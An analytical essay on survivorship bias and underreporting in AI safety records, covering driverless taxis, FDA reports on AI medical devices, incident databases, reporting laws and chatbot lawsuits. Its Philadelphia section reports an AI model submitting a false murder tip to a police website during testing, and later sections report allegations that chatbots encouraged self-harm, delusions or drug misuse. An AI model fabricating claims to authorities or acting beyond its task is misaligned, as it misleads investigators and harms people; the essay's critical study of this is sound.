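Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and ability to win support from doubters. Denrell thought an entrepreneur would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project does the most damage when its founder refuses to give up and keeps raising money.

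An invented example shows how this could mislead someone studying AI. Suppose 100 companies test a medical chatbot for a year before releasing it, and another 100 release theirs immediately. The careful companies have no serious failures and gain 5 million users each. Half of the hasty companies cause a serious failure and withdraw their product, while the other half gain 10 million users each because of their head start. Counting all 200 companies, the hasty ones average no more users than the careful ones, and 50 of them have caused serious failures. But a consultant who looks only at the chatbots still in use will find 150 clean records and see that the hasty companies have twice as many users.

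Cruise's taxi service has closed, so a survey of driverless taxis operating in San Francisco today would not include it. In Chen and Shladover's figures up to August 2023, Waymo and Cruise together had 58 crashes in 1.72 million driverless miles, or about 34 per million. Leaving out Cruise lowers the rate to 14 per million, which makes the early record of driverless taxis in the city look more than twice as good.

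Anyone who studied only Waymo might also credit its safety to remote assistance and restricted areas, which Cruise had too. Cruise was at least investigated at length, but Krakovsky notes that information about failed strategies usually becomes scarce because the companies that tried them close or change course.

Survivorship can also look like learning. Liu and Tsay describe a model in which companies' fortunes rise and fall at random, and a company closes when its resources run out. Older companies eventually become less likely to fail, although none has improved, because the survivors built up reserves through early luck. Lee and colleagues found that the risk of a first recall for AI medical devices also falls with age. Manufacturers may have been correcting faults, but the risk would fall anyway if the worst devices were recalled early, because those not yet recalled would be sounder.

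Similar practices can lead to opposite outcomes even within one organisation. In the talk *Inspiring the Pursuit of Success & Averting Drift into Failure*, the safety researcher Dekker (2018) says that about one hospital patient in 13 leaves sicker than they arrived, and that investigations of such cases find miscalculations, poor communication and ignored guidelines. Dekker's team found the same problems in the cases that went well. Dekker first attributed the difference to luck, then argued that good outcomes also depended on people willing to call a halt under pressure. The talk gives no data for either claim.

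### Deepwater Horizon

A clean record can also be genuine but cover the wrong kind of accident. On 20 April 2010, four senior managers flew out to the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Two worked for BP, which was drilling the well, and two for Transocean, which owned the rig. They came partly to celebrate the rig's excellent injury rate, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016). Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety* adds that the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss work.

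About seven hours after they arrived, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists 11 dead, 17 seriously injured, and a reported 4 million barrels of oil released.

There had been signs for hours that oil and gas were rising up the well. All four visitors had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. Hopkins argues in *Management Walk-Arounds* that they would almost certainly have recognised the danger and stopped work if they had been watching the well. But they took safety to mean preventing slips, trips and falls.

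The Chemical Safety Board calls this *personal safety* and distinguishes it from *process safety*, which means preventing explosions, fires and large releases. Protective gear can reduce everyday injuries, but it does not prevent blowouts. Preventing a blowout depends on such things as sound cement, correct pressure tests and a crew that quickly notices oil or gas entering the well.

The companies did have evidence about process safety. On 8 March, six weeks before the disaster, oil or gas entered the same well and the crew was slow to respond. A BP manager later called the response "very poor", but neither company investigated what it meant for safety. Transocean recorded 71 such events across its rigs in 2009. An injury rate would include one only if somebody got hurt.

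The injury rate barely reflected the disaster either. Transocean (2011) told the US financial regulator that its rate counted a death as one event, the same as an injury that needed more than first aid. The rate for 2010 was 0.74 per 200,000 hours worked, slightly lower than the year before. Transocean beat its target on a second measure, which gave more weight to severe incidents. Based on these figures, it told shareholders that 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The bonus formula would have paid its top executives 115% of their target for safety, but a board committee reduced this to 67.4% because of the deaths.

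The Chemical Safety Board lists six other sites where a good injury record came before or alongside a major accident. In 2004 the head of BP praised the company's Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" on safety, and an explosion there the following March killed 15 people. In 2010, a few weeks after a refinery in Washington state won a national safety award, an explosion there killed seven workers.

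The list has the opposite flaw to the one Denrell described, because it includes only sites that had accidents. It leaves out refineries with low injury rates that never had an explosion, and there may be many of them. It therefore proves that a low injury rate doesn't guarantee process safety, but not that the two are unrelated. Testing that would require comparing how often major accidents happen at sites with low and high injury rates.

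AI deployments have the same problem when their frequent and rare failures have different causes. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes in cities did not predict that its cars would drive into closed freeway lanes. Similarly, a bank could have a low rate of wrongly refused purchases while a separate filter rejects honest customers' fraud complaints.

### Where luck runs out

Defenders of a clean record can answer by pointing to exposure. The strength of the evidence depends on how many failures an ordinary performer would have had, regardless of how many years the record covers. At the human rate that Waymo's researchers calculated, its cars would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, but they had about 182. Chance typically moves the expected count by about 32, so the shortfall is roughly 26 times the usual variation. Luck can't explain a gap that large, though the human benchmark may be too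 high.

Even a smaller record is some evidence of care if deployments differ in how often they fail. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 deployments are careful and average one serious failure every nine years, while the other 800 still average one every three. After three years about 438 have clean records, and a third of those are careful, up from a fifth at the start, so the sceptic is right that most clean records at that point belong to ordinary deployments. After nine years only about 113 are still clean, and 65% of them are careful.

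Near misses are also evidence, because they can show a safeguard working. Suppose a hospital follows up all its patients and finds that its AI tool missed 60 bleeds on brain scans, but that a radiologist caught every one. Although the hospital has no serious failures to analyse, it has 60 tests of its safeguard. By the rule of three, the radiologists probably fail to catch at most about 5% of the tool's misses. The hospital can also estimate roughly how many bleeds would go undetected if the radiologists stopped checking.

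This works only if the safeguard prevented the harm. The slow response on the Deepwater Horizon in March ended without disaster, but it was a sign of weakness. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes without hurting anyone, but nothing published shows that a safeguard protected the road workers.

### The split-period test

Investigators can also separate skill from luck by dividing the record at a date, ranking the deployments on the earlier part alone, and comparing the leaders with the rest on the later part. If the early differences were pure chance, both groups should have the same failure rate afterwards. If the leaders still do better, some of their advantage was real. The chart analysis works similarly, grouping acts by one single and measuring them on the next.

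From the mixture of 200 careful and 800 ordinary deployments, an investigator might select those with no serious failures in the first three years. Over the next three years, the selected deployments would average 0.78 serious failures each, compared with 0.93 for the rest. The difference is only 16%, even though careful deployments have a third of the failure rate of ordinary ones, because most of the selected deployments are ordinary ones that were lucky. An investigator could probably detect this difference with 1,000 deployments, but chance could easily hide it with 100.

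The test must also keep every deployment from the first period in the comparison, including any that operators withdraw before the second period ends. Otherwise survivorship bias returns, because the worst performers drop out before the final measurement. Someone who picked Waymo over Cruise in August 2023 based on their crash rates would have seen Waymo do well, but would soon have had no Cruise taxis to compare it with. Software updates also complicate the test, because a system that changes a great deal between the two periods is no longer the one the investigator selected.

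Some lasting advantages are not skill. A hospital with healthier patients, or a taxi service on easier streets, can look good in both periods. Long survival can mislead too. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that in a simple model where performance is skill plus random variation, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall. Investigators can correct for some lasting advantages by comparing deployments that work under similar conditions. But an operator whose failures are never recorded will always pass the split-period test.

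## The case for unreported harm

The more people use a system, the less luck can explain a clean record, but heavy use doesn't rule out unreported harm. If an AI tool injures one patient in a thousand and none of the injuries is recorded, its record will still be clean after a million patients. *Underreporting* is the gap between the incidents that happen and those that are recorded. The *detection share* is the fraction of incidents that appear in whichever record an investigator uses.

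Underreporting is strongest as an explanation for medical AI. About 95% of the AI devices in one large US sample had no adverse event report, and neither did most of the devices that manufacturers had recalled. Underreporting can also make careful companies look worse than careless ones, because a company that searches for faults and publishes them has more on its record. It is a poor explanation for the safety record of driverless cars, because injury crashes are hard to hide.

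### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database. These filters would apply, for example, if a hospital's AI tool failed to flag a bleed on a brain scan, the radiologist missed it too, and the patient went home and suffered brain damage.

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. The patient's doctors may assume that the bleed began after the scan.
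2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that the AI contributed. The family may blame the radiologist, and the hospital may never check what the software showed.
3. **Recording.** Somebody has to write this down, and the record has to survive. The hospital may not have kept the tool's output.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach a person who will report it. The hospital may settle with the family on confidential terms.
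5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. Its editors may never see an article in a local newspaper.
6. **Scope.** The event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The table follows 1,000 such cases through the filters, next to 1,000 fatal crashes involving driverless cars. The pass rates are invented.

| Filter | Missed bleeds that pass | Number left | Fatal crashes that pass | Number left |
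|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 40% | 200 | 98% | 980 |
| Recording | 80% | 160 | 100% | 980 |
| Disclosure | 25% | 40 | 99% | 970 |
| Capture | 50% | 20 | 98% | 951 |
| Scope | 90% | 18 | 100% | 951 |

No single filter removes more than three quarters of the missed bleeds, but together they remove 98%. Even if each of the six filters let through 80% of cases, only 26% would reach the database (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

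Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim with the means to complain, especially in a regulated industry. One of their examples is a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

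### What a blank record can rule out

The rule of three sets an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate after *n* opportunities without a failure, but only if every failure reaches the record. With a detection share of *d* and a failure rate of *p*, the expected number of recorded failures falls from n × p to n × p × d, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If a clinic has treated 3,000 patients without a recorded failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, assuming every failure is recorded. The limit rises to 1 in 100 if one failure in ten is recorded, and to about 1 in 18 at the 1.8% detection share from the table. At that share, the clinic would need about 167,000 patients without a recorded failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

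The formula requires the detection share, *d*, which most operators don't know. If *d* could be arbitrarily close to zero, as it might be when nobody looks for harm, a blank record sets no useful limit on the failure rate, however many patients the clinic treats. An operator can estimate *d* by following up a random sample of patients, counting all the harm, and checking how much of it was already on file.

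### Adverse event reports on AI devices

US manufacturers must tell the FDA when one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause one if they happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals have reporting duties too, and anyone else can report voluntarily. The FDA collects these adverse event reports in a public database called MAUDE.

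Of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023, 655 had no adverse event report in MAUDE by November 2024. The other 36 had 489 reports between them, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Having no reports is therefore normal, and doesn't by itself show that a device's maker did better than its peers.

The reports that do exist are concentrated in a few products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most reports concerned either a laboratory machine that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone.

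Which product looks worst also depends on how researchers search. Few reports include the device's approval number, so researchers often have to match reports to devices by product and manufacturer name. A search limited to devices confirmed to use machine learning, covering 2015 through October 2021, produces only 266 reports, 184 of them about a single mammography product.

Many reports also lack the details needed to investigate them. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. Location matters for AI because a system that works well on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's. About 73% of the reports did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Manufacturers often can't fill the gaps. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote in one report that the user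 had refused to help its staff investigate.

Errors can also inflate the record. Two of the 943 reports were coded as deaths, and both were about the glucose monitor. In each case, the text either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved.

### Errors that nobody counts as malfunctions

The FDA designed its reporting system for hardware such as stents and hip implants, where a malfunction usually means something broke. Babic and colleagues argue that typical AI problems don't fit the malfunction category well. A model may perform worse for one ethnic group, or deteriorate as a hospital's patients change, without any single result looking like a malfunction.

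Retinal screening shows how large the gap between errors and reports can be. In its trial, IDx-DR missed 25 people with more than mild disease among 819 participants, or about 3% of everyone screened. The manufacturer claims 1,000 or more clinics as users. If each had screened only 100 similar people, the system would have missed about 3,000 cases. The FDA's page for this type of device lists one adverse event report.

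Yearly screening would probably catch most of those 3,000 missed cases before they caused harm, but some patients would skip the next examination, and a few might lose vision that earlier treatment would have saved. A doctor who sees such a patient years later has little reason to look up an old screening result, and the manufacturer can correctly say that the system performed within its published error rate. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the single report about how often this happens.

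The record also depends heavily on the companies it is meant to monitor. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports in the narrower search, hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and 14 were voluntary. Only 7% of the reports described mistakes in using a device, but 56% of these involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of reports about faults in the device itself. Mistakes in use may be more dangerous. Staff may also seldom report their own mistakes unless somebody gets hurt, in which case many harmless ones are missing.

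### Recalls without a report

Recalls offer a rough test of the record, because a recalled device usually had a known fault. In the data Ren and colleagues analysed, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no problem report in either MAUDE or a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. MAUDE alone had reports on only 14 of the 43. The result is similar for the set of 691 devices, which overlaps with theirs. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of those devices, 26 of which had no adverse event report.

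For about half of the recalled devices, an investigator who relied on the two databases would have found no reports of problems, even though the manufacturer knew of a fault. This doesn't prove that patients suffered unreported harm. A manufacturer may have found the fault itself and recalled the device before it caused any trouble, which is how monitoring should work. Some reports may also exist under a product name that the search did not match.

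The databases are still worth consulting. Manufacturers had recalled 27% of the devices with a report in at least one database, compared with 2.7% of those with none. Part of the difference may arise because widely used devices get more reports and more recalls, or because a recall prompts customers to report. A blank record is mildly reassuring, but too common to identify unusually safe deployments.

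### Why better reporters can look worse

Underreporting does little damage to a comparison if it affects everyone equally. If all hospitals record one incident in ten, the hospital with the fewest recorded incidents per patient is still likely to be the safest. Mengesha and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend comparisons between years, since a stable bias cancels out. The search for positive deviants goes wrong when some operators detect a larger share of their incidents than others.

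Suppose one hospital's AI tool causes 10 incidents per 100,000 patients and staff record 80% of them, while another's causes 40 and staff record 10%. The first hospital would have 8 recorded incidents per 100,000 patients and the second would have 4, even though the second hospital's tool causes four times as many. An investigator who used these records to look for good practice would visit the second hospital, and might recommend whatever keeps its staff from reporting.

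In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals, expecting the best-led teams to have the fewest. Recorded error rates varied about tenfold, but the well-led units tended to have higher rates. A colleague who didn't know the rates interviewed the staff and found that nurses discussed mistakes openly in some units and feared punishment in others. The open units had more recorded errors. Eight units is a small sample, and differences between their patients could explain part of the pattern.

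Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang similarly found that large US airlines with more recorded non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that this is weak evidence that reporting helps, but it doesn't support the assumption that an airline with few recorded incidents is safe.

AI records show signs of the same paradox. Babic and colleagues decline to call the microbe identifier and the glucose monitor poor products, partly because their makers may report more diligently than others. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 285 of the 487 records describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of these involved real harm. A company that invites outside researchers to look for weaknesses will collect many more such entries than one that discourages them, which may collect none. One independent research site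 was the main source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, so the products this site examines will look worse than the rest.

The registry's compilers warn that few people report safeguards that work. A blank record can therefore also hide good practice. Suppose two companies let an AI agent manage their databases. At the first, an employee must approve every deletion, and in one year employees block three that would have wiped customer data. The second has no such check, but its agent happens never to attempt a dangerous deletion. Both have blank public records, though only the first has a practice worth copying. Even when something does go wrong, public sources often leave out how the system's safeguards performed, as they do for 390 of the registry's 487 records.

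### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form and submitted it. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

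The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions by its models.

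The tip was a near miss rather than an incident in the sense used here, because it never reached an investigator. It also happened during the company's own testing, not during customer use. But a more detailed tip that got past the spam filter could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The public record contained nothing about the tip for 81 days.

The police had the tip on file but no reason to look at it, and nothing on the form would have shown an officer that an AI wrote it. Only Anthropic could make that connection, so what happened next depended on what the company noticed and chose to disclose. Anthropic said other cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, but it withheld the organisations' names at the request of some of them. A database can't easily match an event at an unnamed agency with other reports of it, and outsiders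 can't verify the event.

The tip would qualify for the AI Incident Database as a near harm, but the OECD would probably class it as a hazard. A company that never discovered a tip like this, or discovered it and said nothing, would still have a cleaner record than one that reported it.

### How incident databases fill up

Public databases depend on a small number of people and news outlets. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database in 2026, it had 1,460 incidents built from 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of which came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors the researchers heard about send in articles they happen to come across, though some search actively or set up keyword alerts. An incident that no contributor reads about is unlikely to enter the database.

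The OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and language models identify which of them describe an incident. This method finds far more events but also creates duplicates. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it may count a lawsuit or a follow-up story published weeks later as a new incident. The OECD's total therefore counts some publicised incidents twice and omits those that never made the news.

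Estimating the missing incidents from the overlap between two databases would give too low a number. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch and mark 100, return them to the lake, and later catch another 100. If 10 of the second catch have marks, the lake holds about 1,000 fish (100 × 100 / 10). The method assumes that being caught once doesn't affect the chance of being caught again. But both AI databases rely on news reports, so a famous incident is likely to be in both and an unpublicised one in neither. This makes the overlap too large, which lowers the estimate. The Agent Incident Registry merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, and it warns that such duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

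Companies rarely add to the public record of AI incidents. The editors of the AI Incident Database began asking developers and operators for official responses, but *From Incidents to Insights* found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received one. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and compared them with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

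Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had at least warned investors about the kind of harm involved. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the company had not mentioned that type of risk beforehand and still did not in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67% of cases in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those involving damage to society, such as harm to the news media or elections. Companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so these figures don't measure the detection share, but they do show that disclosure based on what matters to investors leaves much of the harm out of the record.

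### Who has to report

Laws now require some companies to report AI incidents, but they cover few systems and don't require authorities or companies to publish the reports.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities | Being phased in |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | Since August 2025 |
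| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar handful of developers | Similar events | State authorities | From January 2027 |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different bodies and that nobody is required to combine them. They also think the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Rules for particular industries, such as those for medical devices and driverless cars in the United States, fill some of the gaps. The Philadelphia tip would probably fall below the thresholds in both state laws, since it caused no catastrophe and involved no security breach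 on that scale.

Unpublished reports can still help, because an authority can investigate them and order a correction, but they don't help researchers compare companies. Publication may also change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that most of the insured risk from AI agents is hidden in ordinary policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes. An insurer may therefore pay for harm that an AI agent caused without recording it as an AI claim. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a shared database that includes insurers' private data. As a precedent, they cite a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practices, which they say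 helped reduce deaths sharply.

Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, where pilots and others can describe mistakes they might otherwise hide. But NASA says its reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen, because nobody knows what share of them people report. Operators could learn about faults from a voluntary AI database and still not be able to tell which of them have the fewest.

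### Harms that are hard to hide

Unreported harm could account for Waymo's entire safety advantage over human drivers only if most of its injury crashes went unrecorded. Waymo's cars have 0.67 recorded injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If the human figure is right, Waymo's record would have to be missing about 82% of its injury crashes (1 − 0.67 / 3.77) for its cars to be no safer than human drivers. Even with the lower human rate of 2.56, which makes no allowance for crashes that police never hear about, about 74% would have to be missing.

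Underreporting might change Waymo's advantage by a few percentage points, but it can't account for most of it. An injury crash usually involves another driver, a passenger or a pedestrian, who may call the police, go to hospital or claim compensation. Even when Cruise kept silent about its car dragging a pedestrian, California's regulators found out within a few weeks.

In payment systems, banks seldom hear about wrongly refused purchases, but these errors rarely do serious harm. Frozen accounts can do serious harm and still take years to reach the public record. Wells Fargo was freezing accounts by 2011, but the federal order that describes the practice dates from 2022. The share of harm that has been detected can rise with time, so some records that look clean now may not stay that way.

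Deaths and large losses are generally more likely to be recorded than minor harm, so a record of serious failures is more complete than a record of all incidents. The exception is serious harm that develops slowly and has several possible causes, such as blindness after a missed diagnosis. Harm that happens in private is also easy to miss. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. They found 12 matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database.

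## Why some consumer assistants have fewer recorded harms than others

The public record has 12 database entries for an estimated 4 million harmful conversations, so it can't show by itself which consumer assistants are safest. A short list of recorded harms could reflect good testing, a narrow task, quick correction, few users or harm that stayed private.

OpenAI faces more lawsuits over deaths and psychological harm than any other maker of assistants, but ChatGPT is also the most widely used chatbot. The companion app Character.AI has faced more suits per user than ChatGPT. Its design is a plausible reason, although its popularity with teenagers may matter too. The small number of such suits over Copilot and Claude is weak evidence of their safety, because a product with far fewer users than ChatGPT could have none by luck.

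### Three kinds of assistant

Apple launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. Both are mainly voice assistants for short tasks, such as setting a timer. ChatGPT, released in 2022, holds open-ended conversations on almost any subject. So do its rivals Gemini, Copilot and Claude, which were released in 2023, the first two under other names. Character.AI, also released in 2022, lets users talk to invented characters and form continuing relationships with them.

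Alexa has little opportunity to encourage suicide or reinforce a delusion when someone asks it to set a timer. A clean record for Siri or Alexa would therefore support the case for narrow scope, but it would not show that Apple or Amazon had better safeguards than OpenAI. It also would not show that a new version that held open-ended conversations would be as safe.

The companies count their users differently. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, while Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in a monthly count but in only one weekly count out of four. Mengesha and colleagues cite 45 million monthly users for Character.AI in 2025, up from 28 million the year before. They estimate that ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60% over 2024 and 2025.

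Siri, Alexa, Copilot and Claude can't yet be called clean. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 13 product liability suits against AI companies by late 2025, all of them against OpenAI or against Character.AI and Google. But it also counted six defamation suits, three against Google and one each against Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a false accusation can be a serious failure too. Before calling any of the four products clean, an investigator would have to search court records and incident databases for it by name, up to the present.

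### What the courts have decided

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to a review of court records and state filings (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). The table separates plaintiffs' allegations from what has happened in court.

| Cases | Main allegation | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Four family suits against Character.AI and others | Its chatbots contributed to deaths or harmed children | Settled, then dismissed in October 2026 |
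| 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to deaths, self-harm or other psychological harm | Pending |
| Nine state suits against OpenAI | It misled the public about safety and misused children's data | Pending |
| A North Carolina family against Google | Gemini helped a 13-year-old plan her suicide | Pending |
| Robby Starbuck, an activist, against Google | Its AI made false statements about him | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
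| Four non-profits against five AI companies | Unfair competition, citing AI agents that acted without human control | Filed in November 2026 |

The most detailed ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, which she brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward without deciding whether they were true. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled before a court could examine either question on full evidence, and the terms are not in the court record.

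Google was a defendant too, but not because of Gemini. It had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, and lawyers argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft is similarly a defendant in a suit about ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. Counting suits by company would wrongly attribute these cases to Gemini and Copilot.

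Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. The app is still running, but the company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will close unless a buyer wants to continue it. If it closes, later surveys of assistants still in use will leave out one of the products with the worst records.

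### The cases against OpenAI

Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco is hearing the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the strict rules for defective products.

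Some of the 33 suits do not involve a death. Fortune (2025) reports that seven suits from November 2025 involved four suicides. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, announced suits for two adults, both now recovering, who say that months of talking to ChatGPT left them psychotic.

It also announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew Mathias into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

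Other recent lawsuits over deaths involve medical or drug advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking the drug that controlled her seizures. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports that another couple blame ChatGPT for encouraging the drug use that killed their 19-year-old son, a university student.

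The coordinated group also leaves out cases in federal court. Michigan Public (2026) describes seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence but did not report her to the authorities. The victims may not have used ChatGPT themselves, so a rate based only on users leaves out some of the people at risk.

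On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main claim is that the company promised safety while its products harmed people, especially children. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

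These suits show how seriously the states take the matter, but they are not independent evidence of how often harm occurs. The eight October suits have the same lawyers and long identical passages, so a database that counted each one would record the same accusations eight times.

### The cases against Google and Anthropic

The parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google in November 2026 over Gemini, which she had reached through a search page on her school laptop. They allege that it convinced her she had serious psychological disorders, gave her information about ways to end her life and coached her to hide her distress. She survived. According to the lawyers' account, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the school's monitoring software sent an alert to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, and the counsellor passed it on to the family.

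The complaint also alleges that Google lets ordinary account holders see full transcripts of their conversations but withholds them for student accounts. If that is true, a family might never connect a child's crisis to the chatbot. According to the law firm Morgan & Morgan's *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a Florida father has also sued Google, claiming that Gemini deepened his son's psychosis before the son died.

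The non-profits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police among its examples. The suit mainly concerns agents that act on their own, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a distressed person confides in Claude.

### Suits per user

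Suppose that a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users has faced 30 lawsuits over deaths. At the same rate, a rival with 20 million weekly users would average 0.5 lawsuits, and would have none about 61% of the time. The rival would need about 120 million weekly users, enough to average three lawsuits, before having none would be good evidence of a lower rate at the usual 95% confidence.

In late 2025, Character.AI had about 12 times as many product liability suits per user as ChatGPT, so size can't explain the difference between them. OpenAI had eight suits and about 850 million weekly users, or roughly 1 suit per 100 million. Character.AI had five suits and 45 million monthly users, or 11 per 100 million. Counting Character.AI's users weekly would widen the gap.

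A year later, OpenAI had at least 33 suits and 1.2 billion users, which reduces the gap in suits per user to about fourfold if Character.AI's figures stayed the same. OpenAI's suits had quadrupled while its users increased by about 40%. The more likely reason is that publicity led families to look at old conversations and lawyers had learned how to bring such cases, though ChatGPT may have become more dangerous. Character.AI's count may be too low, because its settlement covered "numerous claimants", some of whom may never have filed their own suits.

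Gemini, by contrast, has faced fewer suits than its usage would suggest. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey of American adults who had used chatbots for health information, in which 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini. If suits followed the same proportions, OpenAI's 33 would correspond to about 22 over Gemini. Only two are described above, and even if there are several more, luck would be unlikely to explain the gap.

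Gemini may have fewer recorded harms because it is safer, but there are other possible explanations. Many people use it inside a search engine, where they may confide less than they do in ChatGPT. Its audience also grew later, and lawsuits can come many months after the harm. The family in North Carolina sued nearly eight months after their daughter's crisis.

### How many conversations go wrong

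Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the harm itself. They considered conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A language model first searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six described individual people, three described safety tests in which a chatbot had given a harmful response, and three described whole groups of users or chatbots.

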